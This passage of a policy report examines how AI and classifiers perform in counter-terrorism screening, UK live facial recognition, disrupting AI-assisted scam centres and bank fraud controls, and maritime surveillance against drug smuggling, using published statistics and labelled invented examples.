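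There are few public measurements of how well classifiers find terrorist content, and the nearest substitutes come from related tasks. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested several models on 4,500 comments, just over half of them toxic. Of the comments GPT-4.1 flagged, 94 per cent were toxic, but it missed more than 40 per cent of the toxic ones. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, caught 79 per cent when its instructions included added context, but it also flagged more than one in five harmless comments.

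The choice of model can have the same effect as moving a threshold. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compares how well models detect content that advertisers do not want next to their brands. Google's Gemini models caught more than 90 per cent of this content in every category, while OpenAI's GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms. Small, cheap versions did about as well as large ones, which matters to a platform with millions of posts a day. The paper suggests using AI for the first screening and people for the final check. Newer models have since replaced all of these and would probably score better.

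Outside a test, nobody knows how much a classifier has missed, because nobody has labelled everything. *Beyond the pale* (2026) searched for extremist documents in the text used to train language models and, because of a version of this problem, could give only a lower-bound estimate of how many there were.

Test scores also overstate how well classifiers would find terrorist content. In the Balkan test, about half the comments were toxic, whereas terrorist posts are a tiny fraction of what people upload. If only one comment in 1,000 had been toxic, GPT-4.1 would have been right about fewer than two of every 100 comments it flagged, even with the same error rates, because harmless comments would have so heavily outnumbered toxic ones.

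### Base rates: an invented example

The same arithmetic applies to people. In an invented example, 100 people out of 10 million are planning attacks, and an AI system flags 99 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The system correctly flags 99 people and wrongly flags 99,999 of the other 9,999,900, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

Three numbers determine precision, the share of flags that are correct. They are the base rate *b* (here 100 in 10 million), the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*:

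precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table changes only the false positive rate and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.0003% | 99 | about 30 | 77% |

When the target is rare, the false positive rate has to fall to about the base rate for half the flags to be correct. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, since catching all 100 planners instead of 99 would add only one correct flag.

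Whether 9 per cent is good enough depends on what the authorities do with a flag. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,099 files would finish in about five working weeks. Most security services would consider that worthwhile to find 99 attackers, provided ten minutes was enough to tell them apart from the others. If the police instead raided the homes of all 1,099 people, 1,000 of those people would be innocent.

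### Live facial recognition

Police forces run live facial recognition themselves, usually from a van with cameras on the roof. British Transport Police's *Frequently asked questions* explains that the software picks out each face in a video stream of people walking past and compares it with a watchlist of photographs. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the software turns each face into a numerical template and calculates a similarity score for each pair of faces. If the score passes a threshold between 0 and 1, the officers nearby get an alert.

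London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) never sets the threshold below 0.6 and typically uses 0.64, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the match is right. An officer then compares the two faces and decides whether to stop the person. The Met says it immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who is not on the list.

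British police forces publish unusually detailed results. The figures below are the best evidence of how accurately police can pick a known face out of a crowd, though none of them covers terrorism suspects separately, and most of the people the cameras find have no connection to terrorism.

| Where and when | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2025 | over 3.5 million | about 2,100 | 12 | 1,010 |
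| Croydon, fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | not stated | 1 | 173 |
| Greater Manchester, October 2025 to July 2026 | 677,763 | 263 | 2 | 76 |
| Sussex, three months | 180,000 | 61 | 0 | not stated |
| London rail stations, 2026 trial | over 500,000 | not stated | 1 | none directly |
| Holyhead port, November 2025 | about 7,500 | not stated | 0 | 1 arrest or other disposal |

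The London row combines the Met's count of false alerts with the rate in the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, which reports that 0.56 per cent of alerts were false. Together they imply roughly 2,100 alerts in total. The article gives the 2020 rate as 87.5 per cent, so opinions of the technology based on that year's results are out of date.

Manchester's figures are the easiest to check because Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has an entry for each of the 56 deployments. The totals in the table are the sums of those entries. Officers confirmed 250 of the 263 alerts as correct and recorded 11 more as correct but unconfirmed, so precision was between 95 and 99 per cent. One of the two false alerts came in the city centre in November and the other at the Manchester Marathon. Over the same period, the force expanded its usual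 watchlist from about 2,900 faces to about 9,900. A longer watchlist makes false matches more likely, but two false alerts are too few to show whether the expansion had that effect.

People on the watchlist were rare in Manchester too, at roughly one correct alert for every 2,600 faces. Facial recognition still works when matches are this rare because its false positive rate is so low. Two false alerts in 677,763 faces is a rate of about 0.0003 per cent, the same as the Met reported for the year to September 2025 and some 3,000 times lower than the 1 per cent in the invented example.

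By June, the facial recognition trial at London's railway stations had scanned 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000. The false positive rate was at least as low as on the streets, but the cameras did not find anyone the police were looking for. With no correct alerts, precision is zero however good the software is.

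We can learn much less from small trials. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that all 61 alerts in Sussex were correct. Its *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* describes a trial at Holyhead that also had no false alerts, but at Manchester's error rate 7,500 faces would almost never produce one. The Holyhead trial's target was a false alert rate of 0.1 per cent, which is hundreds of times higher than the rate the bigger forces achieve and would allow one false alert for every 1,000 travellers at a busy port.

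The forces do not report how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting off an alert. A force that raised its threshold would get fewer false alerts and more misses, but its statistics would show only the drop in false alerts. Misses cannot be counted from a register of real deployments, but testers can measure them by adding volunteers to a watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

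### Predicting who will turn violent

To build a system that predicted violence, developers would need, in addition to photographs, records of what people post, whom they know, where they travel and what they buy. They would also need records of past attackers to train the model. An intelligence agency or police force would run the system, and an officer would decide whether to open an investigation, visit the person or do nothing.

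Britain's nearest equivalent, Prevent, relies on people. Teachers, doctors and police officers refer those they are worried about, and local panels decide whom to offer support. The five governments do not appear to have published anything comparable to Manchester's register for a predictive system, so this report cannot give recent measurements of performance.

Prediction is likely to do much worse than face matching. A face match is either right or wrong at the moment of the alert, and officers can usually find out which within a few minutes by asking the person for their name and documents. A prediction is harder to check, because someone who is thinking about an attack may not have decided whether to carry it out, and may never decide. If the police flag someone and no attack follows, they cannot tell whether they stopped the person, the person changed their mind or the person was harmless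 all along. This means developers never learn which flags were wrong and cannot measure or reduce the false positive rate.

The other difficulty is a lack of training data. Developers can test a face matcher on millions of pairs of photographs that they already know do or do not match. Attackers number in the dozens or hundreds, and their causes and methods vary. Most of the traits they share, such as anger, isolation and an interest in violent material, are also found in a great many people who never hurt anyone. In the example, a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent would mean clearing 9,999 out of every 10,000 innocent people, and nobody has shown that any set of warning signs can do this for terrorism.

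The two methods can also combine badly. Face matching finds people on a watchlist but cannot determine whether they should be on it. If an agency listed people because a model had predicted they would be violent, the cameras would identify them very accurately. Police would still mostly be stopping the wrong people, even though the statistics would count each alert as correct.

This is already a mild problem with ordinary watchlists. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 may have been correctly identified, but they had done nothing that called for an arrest. In Manchester, 76 of 263 alerts led to an arrest and 59 to no action.

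### The objections and the police replies

The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) calls live facial recognition a mass surveillance tool that could make London "feel like an open prison". It also points out that most of the people the Metropolitan Police's cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. The police reply that they put up signs, delete the data of passers-by and catch people who might otherwise have stayed at large. The Met's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) claims that 85 per cent of Londoners back the technology "to keep them safe". According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, respondents supported a narrower use: finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk to themselves.

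In 2025, police in London made about three arrests for every 10,000 faces scanned, though a commuter who passed the cameras on ten days may have been counted ten times. Whether three arrests justify 10,000 scans is a political question that more data will not resolve.

The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weaker. The Home Office reports that crime in the part of Croydon with fixed cameras fell by 10.5 per cent on the previous year, but it does not compare this with similar places that had no cameras. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* shows that the cameras produced arrests quickly, but not how many of those people officers would have caught anyway. The true cost of the Met's deployments is also unclear, and Garbett (2026) complains in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that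 the force is still not open about it.

In November 2026 the government partly accepted this argument when it announced a law under which police could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. The law would protect privacy. It would also raise the base rate, the share of scanned people who are wanted, and might prevent a repeat of the railway trial. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds an independent body with powers to enforce standards.

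The Met has also begun a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld devices. Big Brother Watch (2026) objects that these let officers scan people's faces without their consent. The numbers from the vans are of little use for judging this trial, because here the results depend on whose faces officers choose to check as well as on the software.

In the year to September 2025, the Met's cameras wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them Black. In its annual report, quoted by the BBC, the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If the share was half, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people out of ten about one time in 18, so the Met's reply would be reasonable. If it was a quarter, that would happen only about once in 2,400 times, and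 the Met would be wrong. The Met's announcement gives no ethnic breakdown of the three million faces, so there is no way to calculate an error rate for each group. The makeup of the watchlist also matters, since a false match usually pairs two people who look alike.

The police have a better answer in laboratory testing, where the testers know who is in front of the camera. The National Physical Laboratory found the system balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the Met uses. The planned law would require independent bias testing of any such technology the police use. These tests can show whether the software treats faces equally, but they don't cover where the police send the vans. The Met says it sends them to areas with more crime, while Garbett argues that its use of the technology contributes to some Londoners being "overpoliced and under protected". If one group lives disproportionately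 in those areas, it will bear more of the false alerts even if the software is fair. Forces could settle this dispute by publishing the number of faces, alerts and false alerts for each ethnic group at each location.

The effect of a false alert on the person also matters. The Met says officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, was treated worse in February 2024, when the cameras misidentified him as his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The Met presents the officer's review as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, but in Thompson's case the officers seem to have trusted the software more than him.

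**Chilled speech.** People may stay away from a protest, a mosque or a political meeting if they expect the police to scan their faces on the way in. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, replies that the courts have found its safeguards sufficient, including those for freedom of expression. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had challenged the force's facial recognition policy and lost in April 2026. Their case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), concerned whether the policy, adopted in September 2024, was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

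The ruling and the police statistics do not measure the cameras' effect on speech. A count of faces leaves out people who stay at home, and a poll in which 80 per cent of Londoners approve of the cameras could easily miss the few who have stopped going to demonstrations. Researchers could compare attendance at similar events with and without announced cameras, or ask people in the communities most likely to be wary. They could also study whether hash matching and content classifiers discourage people, including journalists and critics, from posting about terrorism. Platforms could at least publish how many removals they reverse on appeal.

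## Disrupting AI-assisted scams and scam centres

In Sydney the ministers said the threat from scams is growing fast, driven largely by AI-enabled technology and more dispersed criminal networks. In the text published by the Australian Department of Home Affairs, they also promised to help countries that host scam centres stop scams "at the source". Scam centres use AI every day, but loss figures do not show that AI is the main cause of the growth. Some of the remedies whose effects are better measured work through phone networks and banks in the victims' own countries, rather than at the source.

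### How a scam centre works

The most detailed inside account is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). It covers romance baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online and then steers them into a fake investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders, mostly survivors of trafficking but also managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

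Recruiters for scam centres advertise jobs that are fronts for trafficking. Managers then hold many of the workers through debt and threats of violence, and one insider's employers charged for "breathing seaside air". The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in South-East Asian compounds (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*). UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, puts the workforce at 300,000 or more.

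The scam has three stages. Workers first send large numbers of messages, often pretending to have the wrong number, and ask those who reply about their job, family and savings. They drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. Over the following weeks, they build trust with the rest, using a script and a false identity. Finally, a senior operator takes over and persuades the victim to put money into a fraudulent trading site. The site shows false profits and may pay out a small withdrawal. When the victim asks for more, the operator invents fees and account freezes to extract further payments. A copy of such a site costs a little over $200.

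The criminals then have to hide the money, much of which they move as cryptocurrency through long chains of transactions. When victims pay by bank transfer, the money often goes to a mule, someone whose account receives stolen funds for the criminals, and then to a second mule, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026). UNODC compares the business to franchising because the same networks sell laundering, trafficking and stolen data to many groups.

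### Where AI comes in

In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on the first two stages, which consist almost entirely of typing, the work that language models do best. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them said they had used ChatGPT daily.

**Translation and conversation.** Scam-centre workers paste a victim's messages into an AI model and ask for a reply, or have it polish a rough draft to sound like, for example, an "upper-class professional". They also use it to write to victims in languages the workers don't speak. Some centres were testing ways for one worker to hold several AI-assisted conversations at once.

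**False video and cloned voices.** Scammers use face-swapping software to pass the short video calls that wary victims may demand. UNODC also reports real-time deepfake video and voice calls, according to Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026). The evidence shows that criminals have these tools, but not how many more people they defraud by using them.

**Target selection** has the weakest evidence of the three. The insiders said that workers collected personal details and their team decided whom to pursue. A model could easily rank targets from those details, but the interviews do not show that centres were using one for this.

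None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked workers were cheaper than AI models. That may not last, as models have become cheaper and more capable since the interviews.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the workers' job. They told 22 volunteers they would chat with two people for a week, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers did so for the AI and four for the human. Volunteers also trusted the AI more.

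This is good evidence that an AI agent can win a stranger's trust over several days. It is weaker evidence that AI does this better than a scam centre, because the human partners were university recruits with six hours' training, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. However, the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are far behind the models of late 2026. The trial also used only text, so it did not test cloned voices or fake video.

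### Has AI driven the growth?

The official totals for 2025 do not show the same growth everywhere, and they count different things.

| Country | Reported losses in 2025 | What the figure covers | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $20.9 billion | Internet crime reported to the FBI | Above $20 billion for the first time |
| United Kingdom | £1.28 billion | Payment fraud reported by banks | Up 4% |
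| Australia | A$2.18 billion | Scams reported to five bodies | Up 7.8%, but 29.7% below 2022 |

The American figure comes from SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), the British one from Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) and the Australian one from the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026). The comparison to 2022 comes from the ACCC, Australia's competition regulator. The table omits Canada and New Zealand, so it cannot support a statement about all five countries.

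Only the American figures include a separate count for AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the total. For investment scams the share was about 7 per cent, or $632 million out of $8.6 billion, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI warns that these may be underestimates, and they almost certainly are, because victims seldom know whether a scammer used AI. Kim Sawyer, a former professor in Melbourne, told UN News (2026) that the scammer was "extraordinarily believable" and had a British accent, but a person could have sounded like that with or without software.

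Even a better count of AI-assisted scams would not show how many succeeded because of AI. If every scam centre uses ChatGPT, every scam counts as AI-assisted, including those that would have worked without it. Investigators could measure AI's effect by using records seized in raids to compare how much each worker stole before and after a centre adopted AI.

Australia's loss figures weaken the ministers' claim. Scam losses there rose from A$1.8 billion in 2021 to a peak of A$3.1 billion in 2022, but language models became the centres' main writing tool only in 2024, so criminals did not need chatbots to steal on this scale. In 2025 Australian losses to investment scams and romance scams, the centres' speciality, each fell by 11 per cent. Some of that fall may be due to reclassification, because losses in the "other" category rose by half. Losses might also have fallen further without AI.

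Australian scam losses fell in the first quarter of 2026, but the National Anti-Scam Centre warned against reading much into a single quarter. Over the first half of the year, losses rose 1 per cent on the previous period even though the number of reports fell 11 per cent, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

UNODC's regional estimate is much larger, at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 for East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand, but it does not divide the losses by cause. An earlier UN figure showed an increase of over 600 per cent in "mentions of deepfake related content" in the first half of 2024, according to TechRadar's *UN warns massive billion-dollar fraud networks are on the rise*. It did not measure deepfake scams or the money lost to them.

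There is better evidence that the networks have become more dispersed, but enforcement is at least partly the cause. UNODC says that police raids pushed the centres into smaller premises and other countries. This dispersal may still make scams harder to stop. The ministers' phrase "largely driven" goes beyond the public evidence, which better supports saying that scammers widely use AI and that it probably makes them more productive.

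### Stopping the first contact

Governments and companies can interrupt a scam at six points: the advert or first message, the phone network, the social platform, the bank payment, the cryptocurrency exchange and the centre itself. Interrupting it early spares the victim the most harm, but the benefit is hard to measure because nobody knows which messages would have led to a loss.

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre brings together reports from the public, banks, phone companies and police. In 2025 it referred more than 8,400 suspect websites to a takedown service, which removed about 90 per cent of them. The centre estimates that this avoided losses of A$89.4 million, or about A$12,000 per removed site. It based the estimate on the average reported loss per reported site, which assumes that each removed site would otherwise have caused that loss and that criminals did not replace it.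 Criminals probably did replace many of the sites, because a copied trading site costs about $200.

Phone companies have clearer results. They reported blocking 492.7 million scam calls and 153.5 million scam texts in 2025. Reports of scams that began with a text fell from 77,365 to 29,058 in a year, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. A fall that steep suggests the blocking worked. However, losses from scams that began online rose by 21 per cent over the same year, so some scammers may have moved online.

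Burke said the ministers had discussed using AI against scams. In Australia, Commonwealth Bank has deployed thousands of chatbots that pose as victims, keep scammers talking and collect details of their methods. TPG Telecom, a phone company testing similar bots, says they have taken up seven months of scammers' time. The scam industry has hundreds of thousands of workers, so the information collected is probably more useful than the delay. The tactic will also become much less useful if scammers use AI to do the talking, because keeping a bot in conversation costs them very little.

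Social media platforms are best placed to see scammers' adverts and accounts. An Australian taskforce of officials, police and companies that focused on job scams got more than 29,000 social media accounts and 1,850 fake job adverts removed. The anti-scam centre also referred more than 7,000 suspect Facebook addresses to Meta, though these referrals were only requests.

Platforms are less likely to detect a scam from the conversation itself. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three popular safety filters, the filters flagged none of them, because weeks of friendly messages look innocent. Scammers also move promising victims to encrypted apps early. A platform's best chance of stopping them is therefore to check who is opening accounts and buying adverts.

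### The bank payment

Many scam payments pass through a bank, which may be the last company able to stop them. Australian banks have introduced Confirmation of Payee, which warns customers when the name they type does not match the name on the account. It works against a scammer posing as a known company, but less well when the victim expects to pay a stranger. Bankwest reported that its customers' scam losses fell by 43 per cent in the 2026 financial year. Several other measures began at about the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the name check alone.

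Britain has gone further by requiring banks, since October 2024, to refund most customers who were tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Before then, a receiving bank had little financial reason to care whether its customers were money mules.

Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the regulator commissioned to evaluate the rule, collected data from 23 payment firms covering 95 per cent of the market. Monthly losses in the first year were about 21 per cent below the 2023 average, equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms refunded 65 per cent of losses, up from 54 per cent.

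Bank industry figures seem to contradict this. Losses of this kind rose by nearly a fifth in 2025, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. The difference is largely because the industry counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counted it when it happened. Victims of investment scams can take months to realise they have been defrauded, so many of the 2025 claims concerned older scams. That delay also means Frontier's figures miss slow scams from the first year, which include much of what scam centres do.

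The Payment Systems Regulator says losses fell "due to the policy". The consultancy Frontier is more cautious, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest and where the new incentive was strongest. But unusually high figures often fall on their own, so this pattern only suggests that the policy had an effect.

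Some fraud probably also moved to payments the rule does not cover. It excludes international payments and transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges, and international scams increased. Frontier first estimated the net benefit, after the firms' extra costs, at £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, and if slow scams fell as much as the others, the estimate ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, partly because it expects that AI would otherwise have increased fraud. That assumption is reasonable, but it is not evidence of AI's actual effect on fraud.

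### Setting a bank's alarm: an invented example

Banks use classifiers to decide which payments to hold for checking. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 100 of which are scams of $5,000 each, and can choose between two settings for its classifier.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams stopped | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Money saved | $300,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
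| Genuine payments delayed | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Saved per genuine payment delayed | $150 | $40 | $12.50 |

Because scams are rare, most alarms are false at either setting, as with the terrorist suspects in the previous section. The bank should base its choice on the last column. The stricter setting saves an average of $40 for every genuine payment it delays, but that average includes the 60 scams that the looser setting would also stop. The extra 8,000 delays save only $12.50 each, so the stricter setting is better only if a delay costs the bank and its customer less than that in total.

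Most delays do little harm, but a late payment on a house purchase can be expensive. The bank could therefore use the strict setting for a first payment to a new account and the loose one for a regular bill. The calculation also assumes that stopping a payment saves the money, but scammers coach victims to ignore warnings. If half of those 20 extra victims insisted on paying, each additional delay would save only $6.25.

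The answer also depends on who covers scam losses. A bank that refunds nobody saves nothing by choosing the stricter setting, even if its customers would gain. If it must refund half of each loss, as a sending bank in Britain does, it saves $6.25 per extra delay. If each delay costs the bank $8 and customers nothing, the bank would still choose the looser setting, even though the stricter one would leave banks and customers better off overall.

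### Cryptocurrency exchanges

Once a victim has sent cryptocurrency to a scammer, nobody can simply reverse the transfer. Exchanges can refuse to send money to known scammer addresses, and the Australian centre shared 1,548 of these in 2025. Criminals can create new addresses easily, so the lists need constant updating.

Cash machines that sell cryptocurrency are an easier target. Police in Tasmania looked into the state's 15 heaviest users of the machines and found that all were scam victims, with combined losses of A$2.5 million. Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, has since limited cash transactions at the machines to A$5,000 and required scam warnings. It reports that operators now spot some victims sooner, which is encouraging but doesn't show that losses have fallen.

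The FBI's Operation Level Up, which began in 2024, looks for people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam and tells them they are being scammed. It has warned more than 8,000 people and reduced losses by over $500 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $62,500 per person, and although the figure depends on what each would have gone on to pay, even a quarter of it would be large compared with the cost of a phone call.

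### Raids, sanctions and displacement

Cambodia has reported the most enforcement. Between July 2025 and October 2026, its authorities raided 972 locations, sent home 23,760 foreigners and held 5,032 suspects for trial, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). They also froze over $300 million in bank accounts. The site count had been just over 700 in late August, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026). The increase could mean that police were working faster or that new sites kept opening.

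UNODC analyst Seong Jae Shin is more pessimistic, telling reporters that the centres "were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped." He said they had moved into villas, where the authorities find them harder to reach. UNICRI also thinks the centres have been displaced more than disrupted. In November, Malaysian officers arrested 12 people running a scam from a bungalow, according to AsiaOne's *Sabah busts nomadic online fraud syndicate in Kota Kinabalu* (2026). *Police raids reveal Indonesia as new hub for scam, gambling syndicates* (Yuniar, 2026) links hundreds of arrests in Indonesia to the crackdowns in Cambodia and Myanmar. *As Southeast Asia cracks down on scammers, a new base emerges* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a raid in Pakistan in which police detained 130 Malaysians.

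These cases show that scam centres have spread, but raids may still help. Moving costs the operators money, and twelve people in a bungalow can't defraud as many victims as a compound of thousands. Police also look harder for centres once they have heard of them, so some of the "new" sites may be old. The test of the raids is whether the total amount stolen falls, which arrest figures don't measure.

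After police raided a call centre in Manila, Australian officials used its records to warn more than 5,000 possible targets. In an operation reported on 7 December, the FBI and Thai police tried to disconnect scam centres from the internet as well as arrest people. Starks (2026) reports in *Coordinated scam center compound crackdown in Asia nets arrests, IP address disconnections* that the operation affected 45 scam centres, disrupted thousands of internet addresses and froze cryptocurrency. Some centres use satellite links, which may help them reconnect.

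Sanctions target the owners of scam compounds rather than the buildings. In October 2025 the United States and Britain froze assets of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that they accuse of running such compounds. A freeze works only where banks, exchanges or property registries enforce it, so it is more effective against a tycoon who owns a London office block than against a gang that keeps its money in cryptocurrency.

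Enforcement against scam compounds may also encourage automation. A centre that replaces its typists with AI needs fewer trafficked workers and less space, so police have less to find. Fewer people would suffer in the compounds, but the scams could become harder to stop at the source. The ministers promised to concentrate on the locations that do most harm to their own citizens, and they would then need to target servers, payment routes and software suppliers as well as compounds. Australia and the United States agreed in December 2025 to set up a joint working group on scam operations, which could do this work, though the communiqué does not mention the group.

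### Who should bear the losses and delays?

There is little sign so far that refunds have made customers in Britain less careful, which is the usual objection to them. Frontier found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour had affected fraud levels, and only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule. Banks rejected just 3 per cent of claims because the customer had taken too little care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). People also still have good reason to avoid scams, because refunds cannot undo the shame and distress of being deceived.

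Banks have a stronger complaint, that they pay for crimes that begin elsewhere. In Britain, 66 per cent of these scams start online and 17 per cent through phone networks, according to *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026), a statement from the banks' trade body, UK Finance, reposted by Verafin. UK Finance has an interest in making others share the losses, but it is right about the incentives. A platform that earns money from a fraudulent advert and pays nothing towards the loss has too little reason to check the advertiser.

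Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which began on 1 July 2026, is meant to spread duties across banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Parliament passed the law in February 2025, and Consumer Action's *Wrong direction* complained that it then spent more than a year "gathering dust". Loss figures for the first half of 2026 predate the framework, so nobody can yet compare its results with Britain's.

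The fairest arrangement would refund victims promptly and then divide the cost among the companies that had a realistic chance to stop the scam, including the platform that carried the advert. Banks should also bear a cost for delaying genuine payments, because a bank that must refund scams but pays nothing for such delays will tend to hold too many payments. Frontier said it could not quantify the harm from these delays. Regulators could require banks to publish how many genuine payments they hold and for how long, and to compensate customers for serious mistakes. Britain has an early opportunity to consider these changes, as the Payment Systems Regulator planned to begin a formal consultation on its scam rules in December 2026.

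## Detecting drug smuggling at sea and in cargo

In Sydney the ministers watched a display of aerial and maritime drones, which Deccan Chronicle describes as Australia's latest measure for monitoring vessels along its remote northern coast. The article does not give the model, supplier or price. Drones like these can help find a boat carrying drugs across open water, but they cannot detect drugs in a container on an ordinary cargo ship. Customs officers rely on shipping records and X-ray images for that. In both searches, AI is mainly useful for deciding where a small number of boats and officers should look.

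### The drones and the coast they watch

The maritime drone on display was probably the Bluebottle, an uncrewed boat powered by solar, wind and wave energy and made by the Sydney company Ocius. In March 2026 the government ordered 40 more for A$176 million, or A$4.4 million each, which will bring the navy's fleet to 55, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Albanese Government invests $176 million in new fleet of Australian-made uncrewed vessels* (2026). Pat Conroy, the Minister for Defence Industry, gave the price as $126 million when he announced the order, but that figure is in US dollars, according to Janes. Ocius expects to deliver the last of the 40 by the end of 2031.

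Conroy said Bluebottles stay at sea for 75 days on average and that several were already working off north-west Australia. They patrol at up to about 6 knots (11 kilometres an hour), too slow for a chase. Robert Dane, the head of Ocius, said in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Canberra* (2026) that the Bluebottles would detect an unidentified vessel, then "cue a manned asset to intervene".

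The navy did not buy the new boats mainly to catch drug smugglers. Ocius (2026) emphasises their use in detecting undersea threats, but says its boats already work for the Australian Border Force under earlier contracts. Taylor (2025), in *Uncrewed surface vessels to bolster Australia’s maritime border security*, says their border work covers illegal fishing, border security and marine park monitoring.

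Border Force also first used its aerial drones against illegal fishing. By January 2026 officers were flying them over mangroves and tidal creeks in the Northern Territory and the Kimberley, where crocodiles and shallow water make patrols dangerous. Australian Border Force's *Drones boost ABF fight against illegal foreign fishing in Northern Territory* (2026) claims that the drones extend officers' reach and make them safer, but does not report how many boats or camps they have found. In late November the agency registered seven more drones from the American maker Skydio, according to Australian Aviation's *ABF registers seven new AI surveillance drones* (2026). It will keep using crewed aircraft as well, and Australian Border Force's *Aerial surveillance contract to support ABF* (2026) announces a fleet of 11 from January 2028.

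Australia has exclusive economic rights over more than 8 million square kilometres of sea. If all 55 Bluebottles were out at once, each would have to cover about 150,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England. The navy will presumably concentrate them on likely smuggling routes, but gaps will remain.

A shortage of patrol boats may matter more than gaps in surveillance, because a crew still has to go and stop every suspicious vessel that a drone finds. At the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Press conference* (2026) in Cairns, a month before the Sydney meeting, a reporter told Burke that several Border Force patrol boats had been under maintenance there for a very long time. Burke replied that the agency had always shared vessels with the military, and that officials were working on what uncrewed boats and drones could add. A few weeks earlier, a boat had landed illegally on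 a beach north of Weipa, in Queensland, and locals had reported it. The presenter of a radio interview with Burke recalled him saying at the time that the system was working because the authorities had found those on board. That is partly fair, but the authorities did not stop the boat before it reached the beach.

### Finding vessels that have gone dark

Most large ships must broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. A smuggler can switch the transmitter off, but the vessel may still show up on radar, in satellite images or on underwater microphones. Surveillance software plots radar contacts and ships from satellite images on one map, estimates where each ship on AIS was at the same moment, and matches the two sets. A contact with no AIS match is called a "dark" vessel.

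AI classifiers find ships in satellite images and distinguish small hulls from breaking waves. Other models learn normal traffic patterns and flag a ship that stops in mid-ocean, meets another vessel or broadcasts a position that doesn't match radar. Satellites pass over only at intervals, so the software also has to estimate where a vessel has gone since the last image.

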